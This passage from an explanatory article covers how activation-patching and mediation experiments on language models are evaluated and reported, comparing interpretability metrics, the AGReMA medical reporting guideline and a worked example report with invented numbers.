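Asiaee says that the method doesn't determine which metric researchers should use. Even a narrow interval around a score doesn't show how much the score would change under a different metric. In one experiment, strong interventions gave a fidelity of 0.674 when the score counted changed predictions and 0.578 when it used a clipped KL divergence, and the two intervals didn't overlap.

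With this method, researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that they still estimate the original average. This gave little benefit in the published tests. The better of the two targeted procedures needed a median of 118 samples to show that a poor approximation of a small network was poor, compared with 88 for plain random sampling.

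Researchers who fix the number of prompts in advance don't need a confidence sequence, but they still need to correct for searching among model components. With Hoeffding's inequality, intervals that hold for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small at once are about 1.5 times as wide as an interval for one head chosen beforehand.

### Five dimensions and a stricter control

The most comprehensive proposal comes from a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They want researchers to evaluate every interpretability method on five dimensions:

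| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which the effect exceeds a threshold |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Overlap between the components found with different seeds |
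| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when they are ablated |
| Human interpretability | Do the explanations help people? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

Researchers would first define the behaviour and the baselines, then repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings, and report the results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable ones. This would make it harder to publish only the most favourable score.

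However, the formulas are not on a common scale. Recovery, which Barez and colleagues list under attribution faithfulness, divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Their necessity and sufficiency scores divide by the clean score alone. In the running example, if the component acts directly on the output, the three scores are:

- recovery: (−2 + 4) / 8 = 25%
- necessity: 1 − 1/4 = 75%
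- sufficiency: −2/4 = −50%

All three are percentages of a logit difference for one component, but they are not shares of the same quantity. The specificity score depends on how many control behaviours are tested, because it divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and control behaviours. If the target effect is 2 and each control effect is 0.5, specificity is 50% with four controls and 33% with eight. Barez and colleagues say that these metrics are not uniquely correct, and that evaluating all five dimensions may be impractical for large studies.

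They recommend comparing a component with random ones of the same size. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) suggests that this test may be too easy. The paper studied whether models use a misleading hint when they explain their answers. In the most striking case, a learned direction for the hint had a larger effect than random directions of matching geometry, with all three random seeds. But a new direction, fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which hint the model had received.

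Eftekharizadeh recommends subtracting the effect of a control intervention and checking that both interventions change the activations by similar amounts. Researchers should also use separate data to choose where to intervene, and analyse the test data only once. Kadu and colleagues ask researchers to record whether they set their decision criteria before or after looking at the data.

### The guideline for mediation analysis in medicine

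Medicine already has a reporting guideline for indirect effects. Cashin, McAuley and colleagues (2020) set out the plan for it in *Development of A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses (AGReMA)*. An overview of 54 systematic reviews had shown that studies often left out basic information. In 14 of those reviews, the missing information included effect sizes and measures of precision.

*A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies*, which Lee, Cashin and colleagues published in September 2021, took more than two years to develop. They invited 40 experts, and 19 took part in three rounds of rating possible items. Fifteen people then settled the list of items at a two-day meeting in April 2020, and 21 reviewers and potential users commented on drafts that November. The guideline has 25 items for studies mainly about mediation and a short form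 of nine for other studies. The short form covers the objectives, the effects of interest, the causal assumptions, the measurements, the statistical methods, the participants, the estimates, the limitations and the interpretation.

Most of the list carries over to language models, with some changes:

| AGReMA item | Equivalent in a patching experiment |
|---|---|
| Effects of interest | The component, direction, effect formula and normalisation |
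| Measurement | The output metric, and where the researcher reads and replaces the activation |
| Participants | The prompts, the filters and the number removed; no prompt drops out halfway |
| Causal assumptions | Hidden common causes of mediator and outcome are no longer a problem, because the researcher sets the component's value. Assumptions about what the component represents remain |
| Outcomes and estimates | How far the activation moves and how much the output changes, with intervals |
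| Study registration | The choices fixed before the test |
| Data and code | The same, but more important |
| Ethical approval | Usually not needed |

AGReMA only encourages authors to share data and code. This item could be central for language models, because anyone with the weights can repeat a patching experiment exactly, which is impossible for a trial on patients. Code still can't replace the written record. CausalGym's released code swapped two lists of token positions, and researchers could recognise the mistake only because they knew what the code was meant to do. Outsiders also can't rerun an experiment if a company withholds the model.

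Naming the effect isn't always enough. The AGReMA glossary defines the natural indirect effect as the effect that passes through the mediator, but doesn't specify the treatment under which to measure it. A patching paper could follow that definition and still leave readers unsure whether it used denoising or noising. Lee and colleagues quote a clearer example, which compares the risk of a cardiovascular event at the blood pressure levels expected under intensive and standard therapy, with patients receiving intensive therapy in both cases.

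A checklist also doesn't guarantee good reporting. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* checked published studies against several AGReMA items. Most named their main effect, but most did not report the estimated effect of the mediator on the outcome.

### One standard or a minimum record?

If every paper followed a single standard, with the same counterfactual, metric and formula, readers could compare results directly, pool them across studies and recognise a failed replication. Lan and colleagues expect a shared format to make automated comparison and meta-analysis feasible. MIB shows that a fixed test can work when the goal is to rank methods.

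One objection to a standard is that researchers ask different questions, so allowing only one metric or one direction of patching would make some of them report results that don't answer theirs. For example, a logit difference suits a study of how a head shifts the model's odds between two names, but not a study of how often users will see a different answer.

A standard can also entrench a mistake. If the field had settled on one in 2022, it might well have chosen to corrupt inputs with random noise and measure changes in probability, as in the influential study by Meng and colleagues. Researchers following that standard would have had trouble detecting attention heads that lower the probability of an answer that is already unlikely. Later researchers would have had a reason to keep the standard anyway, since changing it would make new results hard to compare with earlier ones.

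Lan and colleagues reply to such worries that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and should not be taken as proof of correctness. They also think that general techniques such as activation patching will last even if particular methods change. *A New Tool for Reporting Mediation Analyses* (VanderWeele, Cashin and colleagues, 2022) likewise presents AGReMA as an aid to reflection and explicitly not as a requirement for every paper.

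A middle position, which seems best for ordinary research papers, is to require a minimum record and let researchers choose the primary metric. Many of the differences between published measures come only from the arithmetic applied to the same few runs, so readers with the raw scores can convert one measure to another. Later researchers could also use the record to recalculate old results with a better metric.

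If authors are free to choose their metric, they could try five and feature the one with the largest effect. They should choose the primary metric before the final test and publish the others as well. A minimum record also can't make experiments comparable if they used different counterfactuals. Competitions and benchmarks still need a single fixed measure, because they have to produce a ranking.

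### A complete report of one experiment

The following report shows what such a record could contain. All the numbers are invented.

- **Model:** a 24-layer model with 16 heads per layer and public weights, with the exact version named
- **Prompts:** 400 pairs of IOI prompts; the researchers removed another 12 because the model ranked the names wrongly on at least one prompt of the pair
- **Counterfactual:** the other name in place of the repeated one, so that the right answer changes
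- **Component and position:** the output of head 3 in layer 14, at the final token only
- **Selection:** this head had the largest denoising effect of all 384 heads on 100 separate pairs
- **Direction:** denoising and noising
- **Primary metric, fixed in advance:** the logit of the clean prompt's right name minus that of the other name
- **Second metric:** the probability of the right name
- **Control:** the same head's output from a prompt with two unrelated names, patched into the corrupted run
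- **Size of the change:** the denoising patch moves the head's output by an average norm of 8.3, and the control by 8.6

These are the average scores in each run:

| Run | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Combined probability of both names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +3.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Corrupted | −3.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Denoising patch | −1.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Noising patch | +2.24 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
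| Control patch | −2.40 | 0.07 | 0.62 |

The effects follow by subtraction, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Quantity | Logit difference | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 6.80 (6.60 to 7.00) | 100% |
| Denoising effect | 1.70 (1.61 to 1.79) | 25.0% (24.0% to 26.0%) |
| Noising effect | 1.36 (1.28 to 1.44) | 20.0% (19.1% to 20.9%) |

The shares are ratios of means. Their intervals use Fieller's method and assume a correlation across pairs of 0.6 between each effect and the total.

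In the control, patching in the signal for an unrelated name raises the logit difference by 0.80, presumably because it removes the head's support for the wrong name. Only the remaining 0.90 of the denoising effect depends on the patch carrying the right name. The two patches change the head's output by similar amounts, so the size of the change is unlikely to explain the difference between their effects.

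Readers can now convert the result into several other measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability, as in Meng and colleagues | 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09 | Average probabilities |
| Interaction | 1.36 − 1.70 = −0.34 | Average scores in all four runs |
| Patched score divided by the clean score | −1.50 / 3.60 = −42% | Average scores |
| Necessity, as in Barez and colleagues | 1 − 2.24 / 3.60 = 38% | Average scores |
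| Average effect divided by average norm | 1.70 / 8.3 = 0.20 | Average scores and the norm |
| Mean of ratios | Divide for each pair, then average | Scores for every pair |
| Proportional change in odds, as in Vig and colleagues | At least exp(1.70) − 1 = 4.5 | Average scores for this lower limit, scores for every pair for the exact value |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Not possible from these scores | The full output distributions, or a calculation during the runs |

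The lower limit for the change in odds can be far below the true value. For example, if the effects on individual pairs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.90, the average proportional change would be 7.2 instead of 4.5.

The authors should therefore also publish a file with both names' logits and probabilities for every pair in every run. With five runs, that is only 8,000 numbers. Readers can't convert these numbers into the effect for another counterfactual, head or token position. They have to run the model again, which they can do with the public weights, prompts and code.
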